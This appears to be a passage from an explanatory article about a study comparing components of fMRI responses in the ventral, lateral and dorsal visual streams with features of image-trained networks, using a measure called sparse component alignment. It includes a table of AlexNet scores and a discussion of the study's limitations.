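R gives the strength of 20 components for each image, and W gives each component's weight in each voxel. No entry in either matrix can be negative, and the method favours solutions in which most entries are small. As a result, rotating the responses generally produces different components.

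The components differed between the streams. The most consistent ones in the ventral stream responded to scenes, faces, bodies, food and text. Those in the lateral stream responded to group interactions, implied motion, hand actions, scenes and reachable spaces, and those in the dorsal stream responded to scenes and implied motion. The researchers had not specified any of these in advance.

They then used the components to compare brains with networks. They scored each pair of images by the fraction of 50 runs in which both images activated the same component most strongly, so a pair that did so in 40 runs would score 0.8. Their measure, sparse component alignment, is the correlation between a network's scores and a brain's scores. The table gives AlexNet's results on this measure and the two usual ones. Values from different measures are not comparable.

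| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Weighted sums, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

With weighted sums, the trained network fitted the dorsal stream best. With sparse component alignment, it fitted the ventral stream more than three times as well as the dorsal stream, where it scored close to an untrained network. Marvi and colleagues found the same pattern in other convolutional networks and in vision transformers. They conclude that the features of networks trained on images are arranged much like those of the ventral stream, and that the usual methods miss this because they ignore rotations.

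Ignoring rotations can't be the whole reason, because RSA also ignores them and the ventral stream still scored highest. The way researchers compare components also matters. When Marvi and colleagues matched each network component directly to one brain component, the similarity was modest for all three streams, although this measure also depends on the components. Saha and colleagues went beyond whole-network scores in another way, showing that their style and content subspaces best predicted different visual areas.

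The low dorsal scores don't decide between the explanations either. The networks learned from still photographs and the people in the scanner saw only still photographs, which may reveal little of what the dorsal stream does. Marvi and colleagues suggest that networks trained on video might fit motion-sensitive responses better. They interpreted each component from the pictures that activated it most and from people's ratings of the prominence of subjects such as faces and moving figures. They could easily have failed to recognise a component that responded to any object on the left of the picture.
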